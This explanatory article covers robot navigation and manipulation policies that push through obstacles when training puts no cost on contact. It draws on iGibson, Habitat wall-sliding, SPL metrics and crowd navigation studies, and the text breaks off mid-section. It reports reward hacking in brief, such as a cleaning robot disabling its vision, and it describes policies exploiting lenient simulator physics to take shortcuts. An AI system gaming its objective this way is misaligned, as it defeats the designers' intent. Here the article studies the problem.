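# Robot policies that push through obstacles because training put no cost on contact

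## What does it mean for a robot policy to push through obstacles?

A robot policy is a learned rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Developers often train a policy by scoring its attempts at a task, and if the score covers only the task, the robot will often bump, drag or knock over whatever is in the way. For example, a small wheeled robot in a simulated house might have to reach a point on the far side of a room, with a chair on the direct route. The robot drives into the chair, shoves it aside and reaches the target. The training program adds 10 points for the arrival, deducts nothing for hitting the chair and records a full success.

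Xia, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Gibson Benchmark (iGibson 0.5)*, placed simulated robots in digital scans of real interiors, where chairs, desks, doors, sofas and tables could move if pushed hard enough. They also scattered ten smaller obstacles on the floor, such as baskets, shoes, pots and toys. Some robots lost points during training for touching any of these objects. Robots trained without this penalty kept to the shortest route and pushed any objects on it that they were strong enough to move.

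### How a score shapes a policy

Xia and colleagues used reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error. An *episode* is one attempt at the task. In their experiment, each episode began at a random spot in the building and ended when the robot reached its target or after 1,000 time steps, which would be 100 seconds on a real robot. At each step, the training program computes a *reward*, a number that rates what just happened. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the AI company OpenAI's online introduction to reinforcement learning, defines the problem as finding the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all the ways an episode might turn out.

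The reward in the scanned interiors had three terms:

reward at each step = 10 (on arrival) + distance gained toward the target − *k* (if the robot touches an object)

The middle term turns negative when the robot moves away from its target. The number *k* is a contact penalty, and Xia and colleagues tried it at 0, 0.1 and 1. At 0 the last term disappears, and no remaining term refers to the chair. (A designer can also keep contact out of the reward altogether, record it as a separate cost and set a limit on that cost.)

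In current work, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical weights in many small steps. After a batch of episodes, the training program shifts the weights so that actions followed by a better return than expected become more likely. It treats a shove the same way as a turn of the wheels. If the robot shoved the chair and then collected its 10 points, the shove becomes more likely, along with the steering that led up to it. Many set-ups also shrink each reward slightly for every step of delay, so a short path through the chair usually brings a higher return than a long path around it.

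Much of this trial and error takes place in simulation because, as Xia and colleagues note, real robots are expensive and letting them touch things creates safety risks. Simulation is also faster. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (2025) used the simulator Isaac Gym to run 4,096 robots in parallel on a single graphics processor. Policies trained in simulation can then run on real robots. *Local Path Planning among Pushable Objects based on Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Modugno and colleagues, 2023) trained a policy in Isaac Gym to push boxes out of narrow passages, then ran it on a four-legged robot.

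A simulated robot that breaks a virtual toaster does no real damage. In *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021) give this as one reason why researchers who work with simulated robots had largely ignored collisions. The other reason they give is that accurate collision detection takes a lot of computing time, and simulators are useful in large part because they are fast.

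### Contact, collision and disturbance

*Contact* is any touch between the robot, or something it holds, and another body. A robot that has to lift a pot must touch the pot, so contact is not a fault in itself. A *collision* is contact that the task did not call for. A *disturbance* is a change in the position of an object that the task did not require the robot to move. The three often occur together, as they do with the chair, but not always.

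| Event | Contact | Collision | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gripper closes on the pot it has to lift | yes | no | no |
| A robot drives into a wall | yes | yes | no |
| A robot shoves a chair aside on the way to its target | yes | yes | yes |
| A bottle that the robot bumped rolls into a second bottle and moves it (entries for the second bottle) | no | no | yes |

The wall example comes from Ni and colleagues. They chose to study disturbance partly because a simulator can measure it easily by comparing the positions of objects, whereas detecting a collision means measuring contact forces. They compare positions only at the start and end of an episode, so a robot may move a chair out of its way as long as it puts the chair back. An episode counts as undisturbed if the displacements of all objects other than the target add up to less than about a centimetre. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu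 and colleagues, 2026) treats 5 millimetres of movement by a bystander object as the boundary between touching and pushing. A robot that nudges a jar by 7 millimetres and moves nothing else has therefore pushed the jar by the *SafeVLA-Bench* standard, but left the scene undisturbed by Ni and colleagues' standard.

*Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) tested six published systems that steer a simulated robot through a building according to written directions, such as going downstairs and stopping by the kitchen table. Like a wall, nothing the robot runs into can move. The simulator cuts a forward step short when it would leave the walkable floor, and the paper counts each shortened step as a collision. Depending on the system, between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful episodes contained at least one collision. A score that counted only displaced objects would have recorded none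 of them.

Deciding which contacts a task calls for takes some judgement. *Prism-GRPO* (2026), which presents a method for training robot models, includes a strict rule for a task in which an arm lifts a pot. The rule counts any contact with the table or the wall as a collision, along with any nudge that moves another object, no matter how light, but it allows the arm to grip the pot as firmly as it likes. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) points out that a robot can touch the table while it picks up a cup, and that it might have to move one object aside to reach another. The strict rule would count both as collisions, though most people watching would probably not object to either.

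These definitions matter because a policy's success rate, the usual measure of its performance, doesn't depend on any of them. An *unsafe success* is an episode in which the robot completes the task but breaks a safety condition along the way. In an example from Ni and colleagues, a simulated robot with an arm carries a silver pot from the stove to the dining table. On the way, its arm and body push a toaster and a coffee maker off the counter, and the coffee maker ends up across the kitchen. The episode still counts as a success because the task only required the pot to reach the table.

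Current robot models, like the wheeled robot, are judged by a measure of success that ignores contact. Fan and colleagues tested vision-language-action (VLA) models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. On a set of simulated kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of successful episodes, depending on the model, broke at least one safety condition. Those conditions also cover faults such as tilting a held object too far or overloading a joint, so the figure is not a collision rate. The cause of the collisions may also differ from the wheeled robot's. Many VLA models learn largely from recorded demonstrations, with no reward involved, so the return alone cannot explain what they bump into.

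### The vase example of 2016

The general problem predates most of these measurements. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of ways machine learning systems might cause accidents, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. They predicted that the robot would probably knock over the vase if its designer rewarded it only for moving the box, but they gave no experimental evidence for this.

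Amodei and colleagues called this a negative side effect and distinguished it from reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward by defeating the purpose of the task. In their example of reward hacking, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own vision. The robot with the box does move the box as the designer wanted, and the problem comes from what the designer left out of the reward.

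Deducting points for knocking over the vase is an obvious fix, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) points out that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and a designer may not be able to list every such hazard in advance. The paper therefore considers penalising change in general. A robot penalised for any difference between the room now and the room at the start would also resist changes that other people make. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing is better, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a machine that is halfway through carrying something heavy. The paper proposes testing whether an agent with a simple goal, in surroundings full of vases that are rearranged every episode, can learn to avoid them without being explicitly told to.

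*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) repeated the vase example and turned the problem into a small computer game modelled on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, with a reward only for reaching a goal square. *RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robot arms in cluttered scenes, records a case much like the vase, in which a robot knocks down an orange bottle while carrying another object.

Unwanted contact is an easier problem than the one Amodei and colleagues posed, which involved an endless list of forbidden outcomes. For contact, a designer can list the few things the robot is supposed to touch and treat everything else as off limits, as the rule for the pot in *Prism-GRPO* does. This approach also produces false alarms when contact is harmless, as when a hand touches a table in the case described above.

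### Indifference, and pushing on purpose

Some tasks intentionally involve pushing. Robots built for *navigation among movable obstacles* are allowed to move obstacles out of their way, and their designers include contact in the objective. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Feasible Navigation Among Movable Obstacles with Discrete-Contact Pushing*, use a planner that compares the length of a detour with the effort of moving a box, including how far the box has to travel, and picks the less demanding plan. Yang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Navigation Among Movable Obstacles using a Mobile Manipulator*, reward a robot for keeping its arm against the obstacle and penalise it for touching the obstacle with its base.

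An objective based on the task reward alone neither rewards nor penalizes contact. Amodei and colleagues wrote that such an objective "may implicitly express indifference" to the rest of the environment. The word fits as long as it describes the reward and not an attitude of the machine. The robot hits a chair because the chair is in the way of its task. Training does not encourage it to ram a chair in a far corner of the room, since that would earn no reward and waste time.

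The behaviour of the robots in the scanned interiors supports this. At every step they received the next ten waypoints of a precomputed shortest path, which ignored movable objects and so could run straight through a basket or a sofa. The small robots trained without a contact penalty followed the path through the baskets but left it to go round sofas and large tables, which they could not push. (Their input labelled objects by type, so they could tell a sofa from a basket before reaching it.) They were not seeking contact, since they would then have had no reason to go round the sofas, but they were not avoiding it either, since they pushed through the baskets. Xia and colleagues also trained a larger and stronger robot, the Fetch, which could shift small tables and sofas and learned to push those as well.

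## Why does a reward that ignores contact favour pushing?

A few invented numbers for the robot and the chair show where the preference for pushing comes from. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for reaching its target and loses 0.1 for every time step on the way. It can drive round the chair, which takes 34 steps. It can catch the chair with its body and drag it along until the way is clear, which takes 24 steps, 8 of them in contact. Or it can back up, take a run at the chair and ram it aside, which takes 25 steps, 2 of them in contact. If the designer also subtracts a penalty *k* for each step in contact, the return is:

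return = 10 − 0.1 × (steps taken) − *k* × (steps in contact)

| Route | Steps | Steps in contact | Return with no penalty | Return with *k* = 0.2 | Return with *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive round the chair | 34 | 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Drag the chair | 24 | 8 | 7.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Ram the chair | 25 | 2 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.5 |

With no penalty for contact, dragging scores one point more than the detour, only because it takes ten fewer steps. The 10 points for arrival don't affect the ranking because all three routes earn them, so dragging would still be ahead if arrival were worth 100.

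With a penalty of 0.2 per step of contact, ramming scores highest and dragging lowest, because ramming needs only two steps of contact. The robot still hits the chair, and probably harder than before. Ramming overtakes dragging once the penalty passes about 0.017, and it beats the detour until 0.45, where the penalty for two steps of contact equals the reward gained by finishing nine steps sooner. Above 0.45, the robot does best by going round. A small penalty can therefore change how a robot pushes without stopping it. A designer who tried 0.2 would see contact fall from eight steps to two and might take this for progress.

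The break-even penalty also depends on the room's layout. If the detour took 60 steps, pushing through would save 35 of them, and the penalty would have to exceed 1.75 for the detour to earn a higher total reward.

The experiment in scanned interiors gives real results to compare with this arithmetic. Without a penalty, the small robots went round only what they could not push. In the routes that Xia and colleagues plotted, a penalty of 0.1 added detours round baskets, and a penalty of 1 added detours round cups. The penalty therefore changed which objects the robots hit, but it is difficult to know whether the remaining pushes became shorter and harder, as in the chair example, because the paper's effort score averages the mass a robot displaces with the force it applies.

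### Time pressure and rewards for progress

Real navigation rewards are much like the invented one. *Learning to Set Waypoints for Audio-Visual Navigation* (2020) describes a typical version: 10 points for stopping at the goal, 0.25 for getting closer, −0.25 for moving away, and −0.01 for every action. Saving ten steps by pushing is worth only 0.1 points, but any saving makes pushing the higher-scoring route when no other term counts against it.

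Removing the step penalty would still leave time pressure, because most training programs also discount delayed rewards. With a common discount factor of 0.99 per step and no step penalty, the 10 points for arrival would be discounted to 7.94 for the robot that drags the chair and 7.18 for the robot that drives round it. This gap of 0.76 points is nearly as wide as the one-point gap in the table.

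Rewards for progress favour pushing less directly. A robot that starts 6 metres from its target and reaches it makes 6 metres of net progress by any route, so before discounting this term gives pushing no advantage. But a robot that turns aside for a chair earns little during the detour, and it loses points if the program measures distance along a line through the chair. It recovers those points later, when discounting has made them worth less. Early in training, this delay probably matters more than the final totals, because a policy that has never completed a detour has had no chance to learn that detours are rewarded, while driving straight ahead earns points from the first step.

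*DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) combined all of these pressures. It trained simulated robots for 2.5 billion steps with a reward for progress, a penalty of 0.01 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a final bonus for short paths. The reward had no term for contact. The policy failed to reach its target in about one in a thousand test episodes, and its paths came within 3% of the best possible. The scanned buildings were rigid, so the robots had nothing to push, and the result is evidence only of how well such a reward produces short paths. In a room with loose chairs, the same reward would favour pushing through them.

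Similar pressure may act on current robot models. *VLA-RL* (2025), which applied reinforcement learning to a vision-language-action model, reports that episodes grew steadily shorter as training succeeded. Episodes can get shorter because the policy fumbles less or because it takes careless shortcuts, and episode length alone cannot distinguish the two.

### How SPL rewards short cuts

The final bonus in the *DD-PPO* reward was a multiple of SPL, or success weighted by path length, which is also the usual measure for comparing navigation policies. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, defined it on behalf of a working group of navigation researchers:

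SPL = (1/*N*) × the sum over all episodes of *S* × ℓ / max(*p*, ℓ)

*N* is the number of test episodes. *S* is 1 if the robot reached its target and 0 otherwise, ℓ is the length of the shortest path, and *p* is the length of the path the robot took. A robot scores 0.5 if it always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary, or if it always takes the shortest path but arrives only half the time. Anderson and colleagues recommended SPL as the primary measure of navigation performance and listed contact with obstacles among several optional extras. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) still names SPL as one of two standard metrics for robots that search for an object, and *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) calls it a key metric for robots that follow written directions.

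Ni and colleagues warn that SPL "may even encourage collision" because it rewards short cuts. How strongly SPL encourages collision depends on how the benchmark computes ℓ. Suppose each step in the chair example covers 0.25 metres, so the robot travels 6 metres if it drags the chair and 8.5 metres if it goes round. If the benchmark treats the chair as an obstacle, ℓ is 8.5 metres. The term max(*p*, ℓ) then caps the score at 1, so the shortest detour ties with the push. But a robot in an unfamiliar room will seldom find the shortest detour. If it travels 10 metres, it scores 0.85, so the push still beats an ordinary detour even when ℓ accounts for the chair.

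If the benchmark leaves the chair out of its map, ℓ is 6 metres, and even the shortest possible detour scores only 0.71, while the push scores 1. Xia and colleagues computed their path score from the shortest path through a building with no movable objects in it. They were deliberately studying the trade-off, and they paired the path score with the effort score, which falls when a robot moves things or presses on them. *Bench-NPIN* (2025), a more recent benchmark for robots that push objects as they travel, also scores path length and pushing effort separately, whereas SPL on its own doesn't measure effort.

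Rewarding short paths affects even robots that never touch anything. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out that SPL (Success weighted by Path Length) favours tight turns around obstacles, although a wider curve is often faster for a robot with momentum. A tight turn also leaves less room for error.

SPL shapes the policy itself when it is part of the reward, whereas as a measure it influences only which policies researchers keep and publish. Wijmans and colleagues gave a reward of 2.5 × SPL at the end of each episode. With the chair left out of the map, the robot that pushes would receive 2.5 and the robot that goes round about 1.76, a difference of 0.74. Their step penalty would add only 0.1 to that difference for the ten steps saved, so most of the incentive to push would come from SPL. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) also describes using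 SPL in the reward, but only in the second of two training stages. The final reward was for success alone during the first 2.5 billion steps, then SPL replaced it for another 2.5 billion to encourage efficient paths.

### Simulators in which contact is free to the robot and expensive to compute

Breaking a virtual chair does no real damage, and designers have a practical reason to leave contact out of training because simulating it takes computing time. According to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), which presents a faster method, the work of calculating contact forces often grows at least with the square of the number of contacts, so doubling the contacts at least quadruples the work.

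Designers simplify simulations to save time. Beker, Geist and Martius (2026) note in *Lodos* that many fast simulators replace the real surfaces of objects with spheres, capsules, cylinders and boxes, though their own simulator handles detailed surfaces about ten times faster than established ones. *Galactic* (2023), a simulator for robots that tidy rooms, approximates motion as one of several ways to gain speed. It reached 421,000 steps per second, 54 times the rate of the earlier simulator Habitat 2.0. Designers have a strong reason to want a speedup that large when a policy needs billions of steps.

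Still, the computation needed to simulate contact is a weaker reason for leaving contact out of the *reward* than it first appears. Calculating how a chair slides and tips requires forces, but a contact penalty only requires knowing whether two bodies touch. *ConCent* (Kim, Saito and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a 40-millimetre block into a 42-millimetre hole. It represented the objects as groups of small spheres and calculated forces only for the spheres that had taken part in contacts during a recorded real demonstration. The arm could pass straight through the other parts, but the program measured distances and subtracted points from the reward when bodies overlapped. Graphics processors can compute these distances quickly in parallel, so training can penalise unwanted contact even where the simulator leaves out its physical effects.

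### Three causes that look alike

Video of a robot shoving a chair does not show why it happened. The reward may ignore contact, so the robot does best by pushing through the chair even when it senses it. The simulated physics may understate how much contact impedes the robot, so it learned to rely on contacts that would stop or slow it in a real room. Or the policy may be unable to sense the chair, in which case it could not go round it even if the reward favoured doing so.

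Forgiving physics is common because simulators solve the equations of contact only approximately. Two bodies that should touch can overlap instead, which is called interpenetration. Training can exploit this overlap, but *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, found that researchers do not measure it in the movements that trained policies make. *IndustReal* (2023) reduced the problem when training robots to insert pegs into sockets. The program threw out any episode in which the peg sank more than 1 millimetre into the socket's walls, and weighted the rest by the depth of overlap. Of the versions tested, this one was best at both avoiding overlap and learning the task. In navigation, *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) traced unrealistic short cuts to a simulator that let robots slide along walls.

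*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes an extreme case of blindness to obstacles. Its simulated agents had no vision and learned from a reward for progress and a penalty of 0.001 per step. Such an agent can discover a new obstacle only by running into it. Ordinary robots have smaller blind spots, such as the floor beside a wheel or the space behind an arm.

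The most informative way to separate the causes is to add a contact penalty to the reward, leave the sensors and simulator unchanged, and retrain the policy. If the new policy goes round the chair, the sensors were already good enough to avoid it, and the old reward gave the robot no reason to use them that way. Xia and colleagues in effect ran this test by varying the penalty while keeping the depth images, object labels and simulated physics the same. Their robots avoided more objects as the penalty rose, so the lack of a contact penalty accounts for much of the pushing in that experiment.

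Even if adding a contact penalty stops the pushing, the simulator's physics may still be partly responsible, because a penalty discourages every contact, including those that earn more reward only because the simulator is too lenient. Testing the physics means correcting it while keeping the reward the same, for example by giving the chair its true weight or switching off the slide along walls. If a heavier chair slowed both dragging and ramming to more than 34 steps, the detour would earn the most reward even without a contact penalty. If the real chair is also light, correcting its weight will change nothing, which points back to the reward as the explanation.

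If a robot keeps hitting things after the designer adds a penalty for contact, it may be unable to see them. But the penalty may also be too small, as 0.2 is in the chair example, or training may have settled on a poor policy. The researcher should try several penalties, then improve the sensors while keeping the penalty in place. Better sensors alone are a poor test, because a robot that isn't penalised for hitting a chair gains little from seeing it more clearly.

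In experiments by Ni and colleagues, a robot with an arm completed its task without disturbing other objects in 16.3% of episodes. Extra camera and arm movements, which let it look down at what it might hit, raised this to 17.0%. A disturbance penalty without the extra movements raised it to 26.2%, and the two together raised it to 29.7%. The extra movements therefore added 0.7 percentage points without a penalty and 3.5 with one. The comparison is imperfect because the penalised policies had a further round of training, and the new movements changed what the arm could do as well as what the camera could see. Still, the results suggest that the robot's limited view and the lack of a penalty both contributed to the disturbances, and that the lack of a penalty contributed more.

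### Policies that copy demonstrations

Vision-language-action models that learn from recorded demonstrations can also be trained without a contact term. Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's actions differ from the demonstrator's. *SimpleVLA-RL* (2025) describes two common losses for one such model, OpenVLA-OFT. The official version outputs continuous movements, and its loss is the absolute difference between the predicted and recorded movements. The paper's own version picks each movement from a fixed set of options, and its loss is high when the model gives the demonstrator's choice a low probability.

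Neither loss depends on how the movement affects the room. If a gripper strays a centimetre from the recorded path, the first loss is the same whether the gripper meets air or a glass. Demonstrators usually steer clear of the glass, so a policy that copies them closely will often do so too, but this avoidance comes from the data and lasts only while the copying is accurate. When such a policy pushes through an obstacle, the first thing to check is whether the demonstrations contain that contact. If they do, the policy may have copied it. If they don't, the likelier explanations are imprecise copying, a scene unlike any in the recordings, or an obstacle the policy could not sense.

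Reinforcement learning can also undo habits that a model learned from demonstrations. *SimpleVLA-RL* first trained a model on recordings of a robot arm moving a can next to a pot. In every recording, the arm grasped the can, carried it and put it down. The researchers then continued training with a reward for success alone, and the model began pushing the can across the table instead. The paper calls this a "pushcut" and presents it as a welcome discovery of an efficient method that was not in the demonstrations. Success on the task rose from 28.1% to 61.2%.

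The paper attributes the pushing to a reward that is the same whether the robot grasps the can or pushes it into place. If pushing also succeeds more often, training will favour it even without a time penalty. The task required the can to move, so this was not a collision in the sense used here. But a reward of that form would also be the same whether or not the robot knocked over a bottle on the way. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives an example of such a reward for an arm that picks up an object and places it in a container. The arm receives 0.2 for a successful grasp and 1 for a successful placement, loses 0.4 if the object later leaves the container, and receives zero at every other step, including any step in which it hits something else.

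## What do navigation policies do when contact is free?

A robot cannot push a wall aside, so it should gain little by driving into one, even if its reward ignores contact. In some simulators, however, a robot that hit a wall could slide along it, which gave it a reason to collide. Furniture moves if the robot pushes hard enough, so a collision can shorten the robot's path even without wall sliding. People walk into the robot's path on their own, so avoiding them requires predicting where they will be a few seconds later.

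### Walls

Kadian and colleagues tested whether the better of two policies in simulation also does better on a real robot. They arranged tall cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three ways and scanned each arrangement to make a digital copy. They ran nine navigation policies in the real room on a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, and in the digital copies using the simulator Habitat. Each policy drove five routes in each arrangement three times, for a total of 405 runs on the robot and 405 in simulation. The real runs took about 40 hours, with a limit of 40 collisions per run to protect the robot.

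All nine policies had trained for 500 million steps in scans of other buildings. They differed in their visual input (colour images, depth, or depth estimated from colour images) and in their simulator settings during training.

The researchers first tested the policies under the settings of a public navigation contest held in Habitat in 2019. Nearly all of them reached their targets almost every time in the digital copy, but their success rates in the real room varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.18, where 1 means that real scores rise in step with simulated ones and 0 means that simulated scores don't help predict real ones. The correlation was 0.603 for SPL, which combines success with path length, but nine of the 36 pairs of policies still ranked in a different order in simulation than in the real room.

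Much of the mismatch came from how Habitat handled collisions. When a robot touching a wall at an angle tried to move forward 0.25 metres, Habitat let it slide further along the wall, and near a corner the slide could carry it past the obstacle. A real LoCoBot has bump sensors that would stop it. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even where that line ran through the wall. The simulated robot could therefore cut through space that no real robot could enter, and some of its paths were measured as shorter than the shortest possible route.

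The reward did not penalise contact, and in the simulated physics contact did not slow the robot down much. Training also rewarded a higher SPL, so a short cut through a wall earned extra reward. Other simulators besides Habitat also allow sliding. According to Kadian and colleagues, it is on by default in MINOS and DeepMind Lab, and it is common in software that borrows its physics from video games, where it makes steering smoother for a human player.

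The researchers then searched for the simulator settings that best predicted the real results. They tested the same policies with sliding on and off, and with random movement error ranging from none to the full amount in a model of the real LoCoBot. With the best combination, no sliding and no movement error, the correlation for success rose from 0.18 to 0.844, the correlation for SPL rose to 0.875, and the number of pairs that changed places fell from nine to five. The contest settings already had no movement error, so the whole improvement came from switching off sliding.

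Policies trained with sliding also lost more performance when it was removed. In a larger set of scanned homes and offices, their SPL fell by 0.24 to 0.31, compared with 0.09 to 0.25 for policies trained without it. The two groups also trained with different amounts of movement error, so sliding may not explain the whole difference.

Kadian and colleagues write that policies exploiting sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but their averages show a less severe problem. In the real room, the three policies trained with sliding had an average SPL between 0.58 and 0.64, while the other six ranged from 0.33 to 0.74. A room with a few boxes may have offered fewer chances to take shortcuts by sliding than a furnished home would.

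### Sliding in later work

Most researchers who use Habitat now turn sliding off, but it remains on by default. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf, 2025) lists the settings of six published navigation systems. Five had sliding off. Monaci and colleagues ran the code of the sixth, FGPrompt, and confirmed that it used the default in both training and testing.

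FGPrompt performs image-goal navigation, in which a robot has to find the place where a given photograph was taken. It had reported a success rate of 92%, close to the 94% of DEBiT, a much larger system. DEBiT's vision network was first trained to work out the relative positions of two cameras, whereas FGPrompt learned everything from the navigation reward. The comparison seemed to show that a small network could do without the extra training.

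Monaci and colleagues retrained both designs under the same conditions and measured how often they succeeded:

| Sliding in training | Sliding in the test | FGPrompt design | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Off | Off | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| On | Off | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| On, then off for a further round of training | Off | 65.7% | 79.6% |

The reward gave 10 points for success, rewarded progress and subtracted 0.01 per step, but had no term for collisions. With sliding switched off, however, a robot that hits a wall stops, often gets stuck and usually has to turn before it can go on. When tested without sliding, DEBiT succeeded 22 percentage points more often if it had also trained without sliding. Physics that makes contact hinder the robot can therefore change a policy's behaviour even if the reward doesn't penalise contact.

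By contrast, the FGPrompt design performed better in tests without sliding if it had trained with sliding. Monaci and colleagues suggest that a policy that keeps getting stuck early in training rarely reaches its target, so it gets little practice at comparing what it sees with the photograph. The failures fit this explanation. The policy trained without sliding mostly stopped too early, in the wrong place. The one trained with sliding mostly ran out of time after getting stuck far from its target, probably because it still moved as if it could slide.

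These success rates don't count collisions. A robot that scrapes along a wall, frees itself and arrives within its 1,000 steps counts as a success, so even the 81.7% of episodes in which DEBiT succeeded may include a good deal of contact.

### Furniture

The benchmark built by Xia and colleagues, with its movable chairs and baskets, measures how much a robot disturbs as well as how far it travels. Its effort score averages two fractions:

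effort score = ½ × [ *m*₀*l*₀ / (*m*₀*l*₀ + sum of *m*ᵢ*l*ᵢ over all objects) + *TG* / (*TG* + total force) ]

In the first fraction, *m*₀ is the robot's mass and *l*₀ is the distance it travels, while *m*ᵢ and *l*ᵢ are the mass of object *i* and the distance it moves. In the second, *G* is the robot's weight, *T* is the number of time steps, and the total force is the sum of the forces the robot applies at each step to anything other than the floor. A robot that touches nothing scores 1.

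Suppose a 6-kilogram robot drives 10 metres and pushes a 3-kilogram basket for 2 metres on the way. The first fraction is 60/66, or 0.91. If the robot pushed the basket just as far during a 20-metre drive, the fraction would be 0.95, so the same push lowers it less on a longer trip. Pushing a 300-gram cup for 2 metres during the 10-metre drive would give 0.99. A robot can therefore knock over several cups and still get a high effort score.

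Xia and colleagues trained their robots with three learning algorithms and tested them in two unfamiliar buildings. For the Fetch, the larger robot, training with a contact penalty of 0.1 instead of no penalty barely changed path efficiency but improved the effort score. Some of the contact made without a penalty must therefore have saved little or no distance. A policy indifferent to contact would behave this way, because training without a penalty does not reward it for leaving a few centimetres between the robot and a chair.

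Avoiding the remaining contact meant giving up much more efficiency. A penalty of 1 gave the Fetch its best effort scores but greatly reduced its path efficiency, because it took longer routes and sometimes never arrived. If a basket blocks the only way through, a robot that avoids all contact cannot get past. The smaller TurtleBot did best with the SAC algorithm and a moderate penalty of 0.1, except when the researchers judged the robots on effort alone.

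*Bench-NPIN* measures the same trade-off in a simpler setting, a U-shaped maze with five movable obstacles. Its effort score uses only the first of the two fractions, and its path score compares the robot's path with the shortest one that ignores the obstacles. When a person steered the robot along a short route straight through the obstacles, the path score was 0.86 and the effort score was 0.56. That effort score means the obstacles' mass times the distance they moved was 79% of the robot's mass times the distance it moved. A longer route that touched nothing had a path score of 0.54 and an effort score of 1.00.

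A policy trained with the algorithm PPO scored between the two routes, averaging 0.76 for path and 0.85 for effort over 200 random obstacle arrangements. Its reward included a penalty for collisions as well as points for progress and arrival, so it learned to push less, though it still pushed obstacles. A second policy, trained with SAC on the same reward, had almost the same average effort score, 0.84, but it failed to reach its target in most episodes and disturbed little because it seldom got far enough to meet the obstacles.

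The winning entry in the 2021 iGibson Challenge shows that the physics of training can matter more than the penalty with furniture too. The robot had to cross cluttered homes, and the winning team used only a depth camera and a sensor that tracked the robot's own movement. *Benchmarking Augmentation Methods for Learning Robust Navigation Agents* (Yokoyama, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes a reward of 10 points for success plus the distance gained toward the target, minus 0.002 per step and a further 0.02 for any step with a collision. The robot could move 5 centimetres in a step. If the reward counts distance in metres, pushing a chair toward the target at full speed would earn 0.05 and lose 0.022, a net gain of 0.028 per step.

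The robot nevertheless tended to go round large objects in the contest. Yokoyama and colleagues attribute this to having fixed all the furniture in place during training to save computing time. The robot could not get past a chair by pushing it, so it learned to steer round chairs, and it kept doing so in the contest's simulator, where chairs could move.

Despite this caution, the robot won with a success rate of only 31%. Across all entries, 71% of episodes failed because time ran out. Yokoyama and colleagues suspect that robots got caught on obstacles in narrow passages or accidentally pushed objects into places where they blocked the way. If so, contact that brings no immediate penalty can still make the robot fail its task a few seconds later, and a policy trained with fixed furniture has no experience of this.

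In a separate test, the same researchers placed household objects every half metre along the shortest route. Different versions of their policy had effort scores between 0.92 and 0.94 but an SPL of only 0.13 to 0.16. The robots moved little mass, but they took long routes or failed to arrive. Because the objects were so light, it is hard to tell whether the robots steered around them or nudged many of them aside.

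### People

Contact is rarely completely free in crowd navigation experiments, because hitting a person usually ends the episode. The robot then misses the reward for reaching its goal, even if the designer sets no collision penalty.

*From Cognition to Precognition* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing a policy trained with no penalty for contact. The researchers placed up to six simulated people in scans of real buildings and trained a robot to reach a target among them. When they rewarded only progress and arrival, 53.5% of test episodes included a collision with a person. When they added penalties for colliding, coming within 2 metres of a person and blocking a person's future path, the collision rate fell to 48.1% and the success rate rose from 40.9% to 51.2%.

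Another version of the policy had no penalties but was given an extra training exercise, predicting where people would walk. It hit someone in 43.9% of episodes, a larger improvement than the penalties produced. With the penalties and all the extra exercises together, the rate was 43.0%. Many of the collisions therefore seem to have come from failing to predict where people would be. Penalties can train a robot to avoid people, but they are a slow way to teach it where people are heading.

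The comparison probably understates what the penalties would do if contact were truly free. In every version of the policy that Gong and colleagues tested, the success and collision rates add up to between 94% and just under 100%, which suggests that an episode with a collision could not count as a success. If the same rule applied in training, the policy without penalties already lost its arrival reward whenever it hit someone.

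The robots also scored about 90% for respecting personal space, which meant staying at least a metre away from people. The policy with no penalties scored slightly higher than the complete system, although it hit people more often. Both results are possible because a robot can keep its distance for most of an episode and still hit someone at the end.

*SocialNav-Map* (2025) requires no training for the task. It predicts where people will walk and marks those places as obstacles on a map, so the robot plans around them. On the same benchmark, it collided with people in 30.4% of episodes, compared with 41.6% for the complete system of Gong and colleagues, but its overall score was less than one point higher.

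### Adding a discomfort term

*Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment, which trained robots to cross a simulated crowd of 15 people and varied only the reward's term for discomfort. Every version of the reward gave 10 points for arrival, subtracted 10 for a collision and rewarded progress along the way. Either arrival or a collision ended the episode.

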